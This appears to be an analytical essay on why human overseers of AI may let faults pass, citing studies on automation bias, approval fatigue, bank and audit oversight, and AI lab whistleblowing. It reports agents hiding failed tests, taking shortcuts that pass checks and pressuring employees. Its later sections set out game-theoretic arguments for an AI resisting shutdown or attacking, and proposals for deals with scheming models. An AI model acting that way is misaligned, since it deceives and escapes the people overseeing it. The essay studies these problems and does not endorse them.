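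People seem to care less about harm to someone else when a machine is responsible. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage* (2022) reports that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person, and that people are less likely to hold the company legally liable. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes newer research with a similar result for refused loans. Observers became even more forgiving when they read how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data.

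This is a problem for the view, because overseers are usually observers too. Indignation is one reason people report faults, so someone who feels less of it may let more faults pass. Overseers are also more likely than most people to know a technical explanation for a system's bad behaviour. An engineer who would report a colleague for lying about a failed test may think "that's just how its training rewarded it" when an agent hides one. The failed test would then go unreported, even though she neither feared the agent nor wanted to spare its feelings.

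People may be more willing to criticise a machine than a person for ordinary mistakes. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of earlier research, concludes that people feel less gratitude and anger towards machines than towards people, behave more selfishly with them, and judge their mistakes more harshly. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), participants who played economic games with an AI agent were less inclined to cooperate than those who played with a person. People who feel little obligation to a machine are unlikely to be very tempted to protect it from a bad review.

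### Whether chatbots bring the politeness back

Defenders of the original theory can reply that Heyselaar tested a desktop computer, a technology that has been familiar for decades. She chose it because Reeves and Nass had claimed that experience makes no difference. She suggests that the effect may still hold for new technology and fade as people get used to it. She cites experiments in which people treated a voice-controlled navigation system, the assistant Alexa and a lost robot socially when these were new.

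This explanation doesn't fully fit the failures. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021 as no longer novel, but a navigation system from 2005 as novel. A talking car in 2005 was not obviously stranger than a talking computer two years earlier. Leichtmann and Nitsch's robot was probably unfamiliar to most people who met it, yet they weren't especially kind to it.

If novelty does explain why people are polite to chatbots, regular users should already be growing less polite, and full-time overseers should have lost most of their politeness. The exception would be an overseer testing a new model that does things she has never seen a machine do.

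The number of social cues may matter more than novelty. The 1990s tutor had no voice or face and called itself "this computer". A current chatbot writes "I", apologises and remembers what its user said, so Reeves and Nass's theory would predict a stronger reaction to it. The slower decline that Lazebnik and colleagues observed with human-like avatars is consistent with this, as is an experiment in *No Universal Courtesy*. Its 25 participants were more polite to ChatGPT when they spoke than when they typed, and they also rated it as more conscious.

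But seeing a machine as more human does not always make people more considerate. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) had 32 people spend three days at home with Cozmo, a small robot that recognises faces and displays emotions. Before and after, the participants chose among everyday items, knowing that the robot would choose next. If there were two blue pens and one black pen, for example, taking a blue one was considerate because it left the robot a choice of colours. After three days, participants saw Cozmo as more human-like but were no more considerate towards it, possibly because they thought a robot had no use for the items.

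*When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found that workers were more spiteful to robot supervisors that seemed more human. If people resent criticism more when it comes from a human-like machine, overseers might resent a more lifelike AI system as often as they warm to it.

There appears to be no published replication of Nass's experiment with a current conversational model, though one would not be difficult to run. Participants could work with a chatbot on a task that contains several planted errors, then rate its work either in the same chat or on a separate form that they know the chatbot will not receive. If those rating it in the chat gave higher marks or mentioned fewer errors, they would be softening their judgement. Researchers could repeat the test after a month of daily use to see whether the effect fades. The present evidence fits a small effect that fades with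 use better than it fits strong politeness or none at all, but this is a guess.

Even an overseer who doesn't care about a machine's feelings has to report some faults to people. The reviewer at the online shop can be as rude as she likes to the agent about the retries, but if she thinks the company should stop using it, she has to tell her manager.

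## The view that oversight fails through trust and inattention, not tact

People who hold this view think that when reviewers let a fault through, they usually haven't noticed it, so they have no objection to soften or drop. They may have stopped looking, become worn out, lost the ability to judge the work, or had good reason to expect it to be fine. If this view is right, encouraging overseers to speak up would achieve little, and employers would do better to give them fewer and clearer things to check.

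Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI systems wears down the attention and judgement needed to check them. Much of the research they review concerns ordinary users or older kinds of automation. Newer surveys and usage records cover developers who supervise coding agents. These developers are overseers in a sense, but they also use the agents and want them to finish the job.

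### Automation bias

Automation bias can start when an overseer sees the system's answer before she has thought about the problem. Her own judgement then starts from that answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), she may then overlook signs that the answer is wrong, or notice one and dismiss it because she thinks the system knows better. An overseer who dismisses a sign for that reason is deferring honestly rather than appeasing the system.

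Overseers can also have misleading reasons to trust an agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The reviewer at the online shop could approve the faulty retries for the same reasons.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's margin of error and passed. The lead researcher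 called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

He also described an error that can arise when an agent moves data between Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. These scientists were looking for failures and had no obvious reason to spare the agent. A colleague who checked only the final result would probably have found nothing to object to. The cases show how faults can stay hidden, but they don't establish how often this happens.

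Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Having to read that much for every small question would leave little reason to use agents.

The strength of automation bias among professionals is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the positive studies used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the positive studies that did the same found much weaker evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),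 a pathology study, reports that findings on time pressure also conflict. Overseers who know the work and care about the result may therefore check more carefully than the best-known experiments suggest, though checking one recommendation is easier than checking everything an agent did overnight.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for every command may interrupt its user hundreds of times a day. Almost all the requests are harmless, so the user gets used to approving them and may approve a dangerous one out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of requests, slightly below the company's later figure. A high approval rate proves little, because most of the requests probably deserved approval. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because testers approved most of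 the plainly dangerous ones.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A user who never sees a request cannot be holding back an objection to it, although she may have chosen to accept the risk of not reviewing it.

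*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any command in the script to run. All these reports describe something going wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

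Even careful people can be inattentive to some of an agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

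Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relies on self-reports, and some developers may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

Overseers can also lose interest in slower kinds of review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant. The tutors read its conversations with statistics students and gave feedback on at least five a week. They disliked the repetitive work, the lack of connection with students and other tutors, and not seeing whether their feedback made any difference.

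This is rare evidence from people whose job included overseeing an AI system, and fear of the assistant was not among their main complaints. But eight tutors are too few to generalize to other overseers, and this assistant had little power over them. Their doubts about whether feedback mattered could also have led to acquiescent silence, since a tutor could be both bored and resigned.

### Loss of skill

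In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, but they are still responsible for stepping in when it fails. They then have to handle unusual and difficult cases with less practice than before.

Suppose the reviewer at the online shop learned how retries go wrong by writing payment software. After two years of approving an agent's code, she might no longer feel any doubt when she reads faulty retry code. A new colleague who has always relied on the agent may never learn what to look for, and then neither of them would have an objection to withhold.

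Mitchell and colleagues cite research from several fields on lost skill and reduced vigilance, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. The essay evidence only weakly supports a claim about oversight, because writing essays differs from reviewing an agent's work, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that people miss faults.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not show that practice and better tools cannot help.

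Not every lost skill matters for oversight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The reviewer may become slower at writing payment software and still remember to ask what happens if the connection drops. Oversight suffers if she no longer thinks to ask. Researchers could test this by having developers look for planted faults before and after a year of supervising agents, with a comparison group that kept writing code by hand.

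### Trust in a system that is usually right

Checking less can also be reasonable. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's changes contains a serious fault, and a careful review takes 20 minutes and catches half of these faults. A reviewer would then catch about one fault in every 400 reviews, which take about 133 hours. This might be worthwhile if a fault charges thousands of customers twice, but not if it puts a button in the wrong place. If the agent improves until only one change in 2,000 is faulty, catching each fault takes more than 1,300 hours.

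A reviewer who responds by checking less isn't hiding anything, and she may be making good use of her time. But she may become worse at spotting the faults that remain. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If the reviewer starts to catch only a quarter of the faults, the time she needs to find each one doubles again.

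However, experienced users still watch what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

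Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. If experience made people timid or wholly inattentive, they would probably interrupt less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, or because turning off permission requests leaves them fewer other chances to correct it.

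Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes they stopped the agent because they wanted to take the next step themselves. The figures do not show how many faults users missed.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with justified trust, because a more successful agent should need fewer corrections, but staff who had become complacent would also intervene less.

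People may also feel less responsible when a system leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone. Another AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one. Those with one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more. People in every group rarely rejected all the options, though doing so could not have saved the drone. An overseer who can only approve might feel that the decision isn't hers and so look less closely, but the experiment did not test this.

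### Belief or submission

Some people go further and treat an AI model as an authority over them. Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "authority projection", which ranges from telling the model "you're the expert on this" to treating it as a ruler or a god. Severe cases occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but were rarer than signs of severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300.

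These users could be expressing belief or submission. Someone who believes that the model knows better has no objection to withhold, whereas someone who submits may privately disagree and obey anyway. In the 539 conversations that the researchers examined, the role users most often gave the model was expert, mentor or adviser, which suggests belief. Owner or master was also fairly common, and some of these users asked permission for everyday decisions. That looks more like submission, but some of it was role-play, and the classifier mistakenly included in this category conversations in which users made the model submit to them.

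The best sign that users overrode their own doubts comes from people who regretted sending messages the model had written. Some said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". If they had doubts at the time, they sent the messages against their better judgement. But they may have started to doubt the messages only after they went badly, and regret alone does not show that they feared the model's displeasure.

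The study covers ordinary users, and the patterns that worried its researchers were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development showed these patterns at a moderate or severe level. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner may defer to it much more than someone whose job is to find faults in its code.

### What European law asks of overseers

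The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with inattention than with reluctance to object. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies, interpret output, and override or stop the systems. It also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to remain aware of, but it does not mention fear or social pressure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which could help a hesitant overseer, although the article does not mention hesitation.

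Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

### What an approval log leaves out

People who worry about silence can accept that all four mechanisms are real and still think that overseers hold back. The mechanisms can even make silence more likely. A reviewer who is out of practice may notice a fault but be too unsure to mention it, and a tired one may not want the work of explaining it. Someone who trusts the agent may assume that colleagues will find her doubt foolish.

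Reluctance could also cause inattention. If the reviewer expects ten pages of argument whenever she questions the retries, she may stop reading that part of the code closely. She could then truthfully say she noticed nothing, even though she missed the fault because she wanted to avoid an argument. This is a conjecture, and usage records would not reveal this effect.

An approval log doesn't show whether a reviewer kept quiet about a concern or wasn't paying attention, because the reviewer clicks "approve" in both cases. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

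Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and treating any that the overseer misses as "direct evidence of degraded judgement". But the overseer might have seen an error and kept quiet, so experimenters would also need to find out privately what she had noticed.

Inattention remains the simplest explanation for most careless approvals of routine commands, because users see so many and have little reason to fear refusing one. It is less convincing for decisions about whether to release a new model, because people make them rarely and have more reason to examine them closely. Even with routine commands, some of the haste comes from deadlines, which managers or customers usually set.

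## The view that overseers defer to the people behind the system

Some people think that overseers who hold back are usually deferring to the people behind an AI system rather than to the system itself. The reviewer at the online shop, for example, checks code from an agent that her manager chose and a colleague set up, and the company that sells it hopes to renew the contract. All of them may have something to lose if she reports that the agent is unsafe, and her manager and colleague can make her job harder.

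Deference to the people behind a system would explain how someone can be curt with an agent and still approve its work. This view also requires no assumptions about how people feel about machines, because managers already have power over the people who work for them. But the best evidence for it comes from bank supervision and pollution audits, in which people oversaw powerful companies and no AI was involved. The evidence about AI consists of individual cases, research on developers and other users at work, and one experiment with freelancers whose results partly count against this view.

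### Examiners inside the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had failed to prevent it. Like the overseers of a capable AI system, bank examiners have formal authority over something with more expertise in its own work than they have.

Beim's team interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees for a confidential report in 2009. According to a later ProPublica investigation, he found that examiners were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their bosses, and that managers put findings through so many rounds of consensus that strong criticisms were weakened. Some employees also thought that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks", and one had noticed this within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove that employee's remark from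 the report, but he refused.

The examiners' fear of their bosses could easily carry over to AI, since overseers have bosses too. The examiners' deference to the banks is less certain to carry over. Beim attributed some of it to the ordinary wish to stay on good terms with people you see every day, and an overseer may not feel this about a coding agent.

Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up. The experts the New York Fed hired included Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. After months of work, she concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra and another examiner who was present, specialists assigned to other banks agreed with her.

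Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, wanted Segarra to change the finding. In one recording, he asked why they couldn't "just say they have basic pieces of a policy" and add that Goldman had to improve it dramatically. Segarra offered to show her evidence to his superiors and to let them overrule her once she had submitted her conclusion. He fired her a week later. Another manager had already advised her to sound less "conclusory" and to say "definitely" only when her colleagues agreed.

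When Silva asked Segarra to soften her finding, nobody from Goldman took part in the conversation. He seems to have been worried about his own superiors. He had earlier objected to a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank, and the Fed's general counsel had "reined" him in. He told Segarra that he had lost credibility by pressing that objection too hard.

However, some examiners also worried about how Goldman would react. After a meeting about the same deal, one of them said that tough questions might discourage the bank from volunteering information, although the law required it to answer the Fed's questions. Someone who relies on an AI system to report its own mistakes might go easy on it for a similar reason.

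The New York Fed says it fired Segarra for poor performance, not for raising concerns. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and in the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on its merits. Her recordings are good evidence that a superior pressed an overseer to soften a finding, but they do not settle why she lost her job.

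### The Gujarat audit trial

A randomised trial in India provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the overseers' incentives and measured the effect. Since 1996, many polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator, so an auditor who was too strict could lose business.

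Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
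- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely gave a reading as within the legal limit. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For nearly three-quarters of plants, they reported readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention.

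Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to find out.

Some auditors worked under both audit systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants under the new one. Their honesty evidently depended on their working terms, not just on their character or technical skill. This is the best evidence that changing an overseer's relationship with the people behind a system can change what she reports.

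The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell whether independence, better pay or the risk of being caught mattered most. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Auditors may also have written many of the false reports without knowing of a problem to hide. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full one cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. An auditor who invents a reading avoids finding out whether there is a problem. An AI evaluator with too small a budget could do the same by testing a model only where she expects it to do well.

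The closest parallel in AI is an outside firm that tests a model for the company that built it. If that company chooses the testers, pays them and decides whether to rehire them, the testers have a reason to be lenient even if the model never reacts to what they write. But there appears to be no comparable trial with AI evaluators, and the sums at stake, the professional norms and the difficulty of the tests all differ.

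### Speaking up at an AI laboratory

Employees of AI companies have complained about pressure from their employers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They also argued that whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, were little help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

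The threat to these people came from a company, not a model. But OpenAI imposed its terms on people who were leaving, so the terms mainly discouraged public criticism by former staff. A tester faced no direct penalty under them for telling her manager that a model was unsafe. She might still have concluded that the company disliked criticism and become more careful about what she said internally, though nobody seems to have measured this.

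Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, also cite OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was retaliation, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. If her colleagues suspect it was, they could become more cautious even if they are wrong, as Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict.

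The law now protects some of these people. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes some overseers. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify and weakened other safeguards. The law would probably not protect a tester who reports that a chatbot flatters its users too much. In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

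The United States had no equivalent federal law for AI workers in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September Congress had almost lost its chance to pass AI legislation before the November elections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws. California's protections might not survive a similar law unless it made an exception for them.

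A law could stop a company from dismissing an overseer, but even a strong one could not stop her manager from thinking of her as a troublemaker. Many of the employees Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed had feared being seen that way.

### Friction between colleagues

Much AI oversight is more routine than a dispute over releasing a model. For example, a developer submits code that an AI system helped write, and a colleague has to approve it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

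Among those who answered the relevant questions, 41% felt pressure at least half the time to review faster. Forty-two percent thought this pressure had grown since colleagues started writing code with AI, while 13% thought it had shrunk. One reviewer said of the people who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others blamed the pressure on leaders who overestimated how much time AI saves, or on targets such as merging three changes a week.

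About 38% of reviewers had also become more selective about their comments and were leaving out less serious issues. They described this as a way to save their attention for more important faults, which is reasonable when they have too much code to read. The survey did not show how many serious objections they withheld to please a colleague.

Developers at the company also use AI to comment on each other's code, and 11% of those who answered a question about this reported scaling it back after complaints. One had let an agent post its comments automatically, but after colleagues objected that it was too verbose, the developer ran it privately and sifted through its output. Social friction did weaken a check in this case, but it was a check by AI on colleagues' work, not by people on AI. The agents' comments were also often wrong or trivial, so colleagues had good reason to complain, and sifting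 the comments may have lost little of value.

AI can also make it easier to criticise a colleague's work. In the survey, 31% agreed that people now take comments on their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Interviewees suggested that people feel less ownership of code they did not write. If the reviewer's colleague at the online shop feels this way about the agent's work, she can be frank about the retries without offending him. He may be more sensitive to criticism of his decision to use the agent.

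Some pressure does come from the AI system itself. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 employees of a large technology company whose teams shared their chats and documents with an AI agent. The agent sometimes messaged people privately about their tone. One employee said they now felt they had to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Others moved sensitive conversations to places it could not access.

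These employees guarded what they said around the agent, and their managers' support for it does not fully explain why. But some may have cared less about the agent's opinion than about who else might read what it collected. One compared it to "big brother". Most were also ordinary users talking to their teammates, not overseers deciding whether to approve the agent's work.

One person felt that the company had "thrust" the agent upon them and resented it, but was happy to criticise it in the interview. The researchers had encouraged frankness by telling participants that the interviewers had not built the agent and that its developers would not see the raw interviews. People may be kinder about a product when talking to the person who made it, so the interviews cannot show whether this person would have been as frank with the developers.

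### Users who defended GPT-4o

The people behind a system can include its users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the models people could choose in ChatGPT. Some users protested because their work relied on GPT-4o, and others because they had become attached to it. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 warmer.

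The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

The August reversal was not clearly appeasement. Altman explained it publicly, and a company can reasonably restore a product that its customers need. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because an overseer judged it unsafe, so the protests did not obviously override a safety objection. But they did lead OpenAI to reverse its decision very quickly. Someone who later wanted to withdraw a popular model on safety grounds would have reason to expect strong opposition, and might look for a milder remedy before anyone had complained.

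This case also complicates the claim that the pressure on overseers comes only from people and not from the AI itself. Many users defended GPT-4o because they liked the way it talked to them, so the model's behaviour helped to cause the protests. A system that makes people fond of it can therefore become harder to withdraw, even if it has no wish to survive and the people deciding its future have no attachment to it.

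### When being watched makes people disagree with AI

If the wish to please other people shapes how overseers treat AI, they should behave differently when someone is watching. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested a version of this with 450 US freelance workers. The workers sorted images into categories, saw an AI system's recommendation for each, and could then change their answers. They knew that an HR specialist's ratings would help determine which 30% of them were offered the job again at double the pay.

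Some workers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were. Others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's recommendation. Making this visible reduced switching from about 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, which lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%.

The effects were modest, but they appeared even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them on expected accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good records did not remove the effects. The workers seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. That fear may have been justified, because when some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

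The experiment supports the idea that people who work with AI care what others think of them, but it is evidence against the assumption that this makes them more lenient towards AI. An overseer who does not want to look like a rubber stamp may raise more objections, including mistaken ones.

However, the specialist in the experiment had no particular reason to want the AI to look good. A manager who has spent a large budget on an agent does, and might prefer a reviewer who agrees with it. The workers were also choosing labels for images, and could not stop the AI or report it as unsafe. The direction of the pressure probably depends on what the observer wants, but Almog did not vary this.

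### Separating the system from its backers

Comparing what an overseer tells different audiences can help show whom she is deferring to. If the reviewer tells the agent, "This is broken, do it again," but tells her manager that the retries "could use a bit of polish", she is probably deferring to her manager. If she complains freely to her manager but apologises to the agent for every correction, she is more likely to be deferring to the agent. Ordinary users' bluntness towards chatbots fits the first pattern better, but no published work seems to compare what the same overseers tell an AI system with what they tell its backers.

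An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could plant faults in an agent's work and ask professional reviewers to check it. They would separately vary whether the agent received the review and could reply, and whether the manager who had chosen the agent saw the review with the reviewer's name on it. An independent interviewer would then ask each reviewer in confidence what she had noticed. If hiding reviewers' names from the manager led them to report more of the faults they had noticed, but the agent's ability to reply made no difference, this would be strong evidence that they were deferring to people rather than to the agent.

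Varying the manager's opinion of the agent would also help. If reviewers want to please the manager, they should object less when he is proud of the agent and more when he suspects it is useless. If they are uncomfortable with the agent's reactions, they should hold back in both cases. Companies could look for similar patterns in their records, such as an increase in objections after an agent's main supporter leaves. This would be weaker evidence, because the agent or its work might change at the same time.

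The two explanations are hard to separate if managers act on the system's reports. Suppose the agent at the online shop sends the manager a weekly summary that lists which reviewers caused delays. The reviewer may approve more of the agent's changes to stay off the list. She would be reacting to the agent's behaviour, but only because of what her manager might do with the summary. The manager could remove most of the pressure by no longer asking for the list.

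## The view that taking an AI system's reactions into account can be right

Some people think it can be sensible to take an AI system's reactions into account, and that it's a mistake to call all such decisions appeasement. A company might change how it treats a system because it expects better behaviour in return, or because it can't rule out that the system's interests matter. That is different from the reviewer at the online shop going easy on an agent to avoid an argument, which may lead to customers paying twice.

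Some proponents argue on practical grounds that a system with something to lose from oversight may cooperate more if people offer it fair terms. Others argue on moral grounds that people should not treat a system's interests as certainly unimportant when they might matter. Both arguments are supported by game theory, tests of AI models and companies' own policies rather than by observations of overseers, so they concern what institutions should do more than what overseers do now.

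### Why fair terms might make people safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AI systems that match people at most valuable work, make long-term plans and have goals that people did not intend. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. A developer that disliked its goals would want to switch it off or retrain it. The system would have reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. Each side might then do best by disabling the other first.

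They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone, and higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Either way, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

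An obvious concession would be to give the AI a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed, while still letting humans make it work for them. Suppose an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by using it than by leaving it alone, so neither side would gain by changing its behavior.

However, this peace is fragile. If an unanswered attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer putting it to work, so no division can satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain more by breaking a more generous one.

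Salib and Goldstein conclude that a right not to be switched off would not by itself reliably make people safer. They propose giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. An AI might then supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use on its own projects. Both sides gain from each trade, so both would lose future gains by attacking. Fines might also deter an AI that had property to lose.

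This conclusion depends heavily on assumed payoffs and requires people to have something an AI would buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task, because its time might be too valuable to spend on some of them. Nobody can test this yet. But the argument does not support a reviewer who quietly lets faulty code through. She has not promised the agent anything or obtained anything from it, so she has given it no reason to behave better next time.

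### Deals with a misaligned system

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) applies the prudent argument to less powerful systems. A schemer is an AI that secretly works towards goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a schemer has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The newer model may not share its goals, so the schemer could have little to gain from sabotaging efforts to make that model safe. It might prefer to be paid for admitting that it is scheming.

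Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses it knew about. Once people had verified some of this help, the AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless, such as computing time or a favourite charity. Most of the money would probably stay invested until investigators with better tools could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

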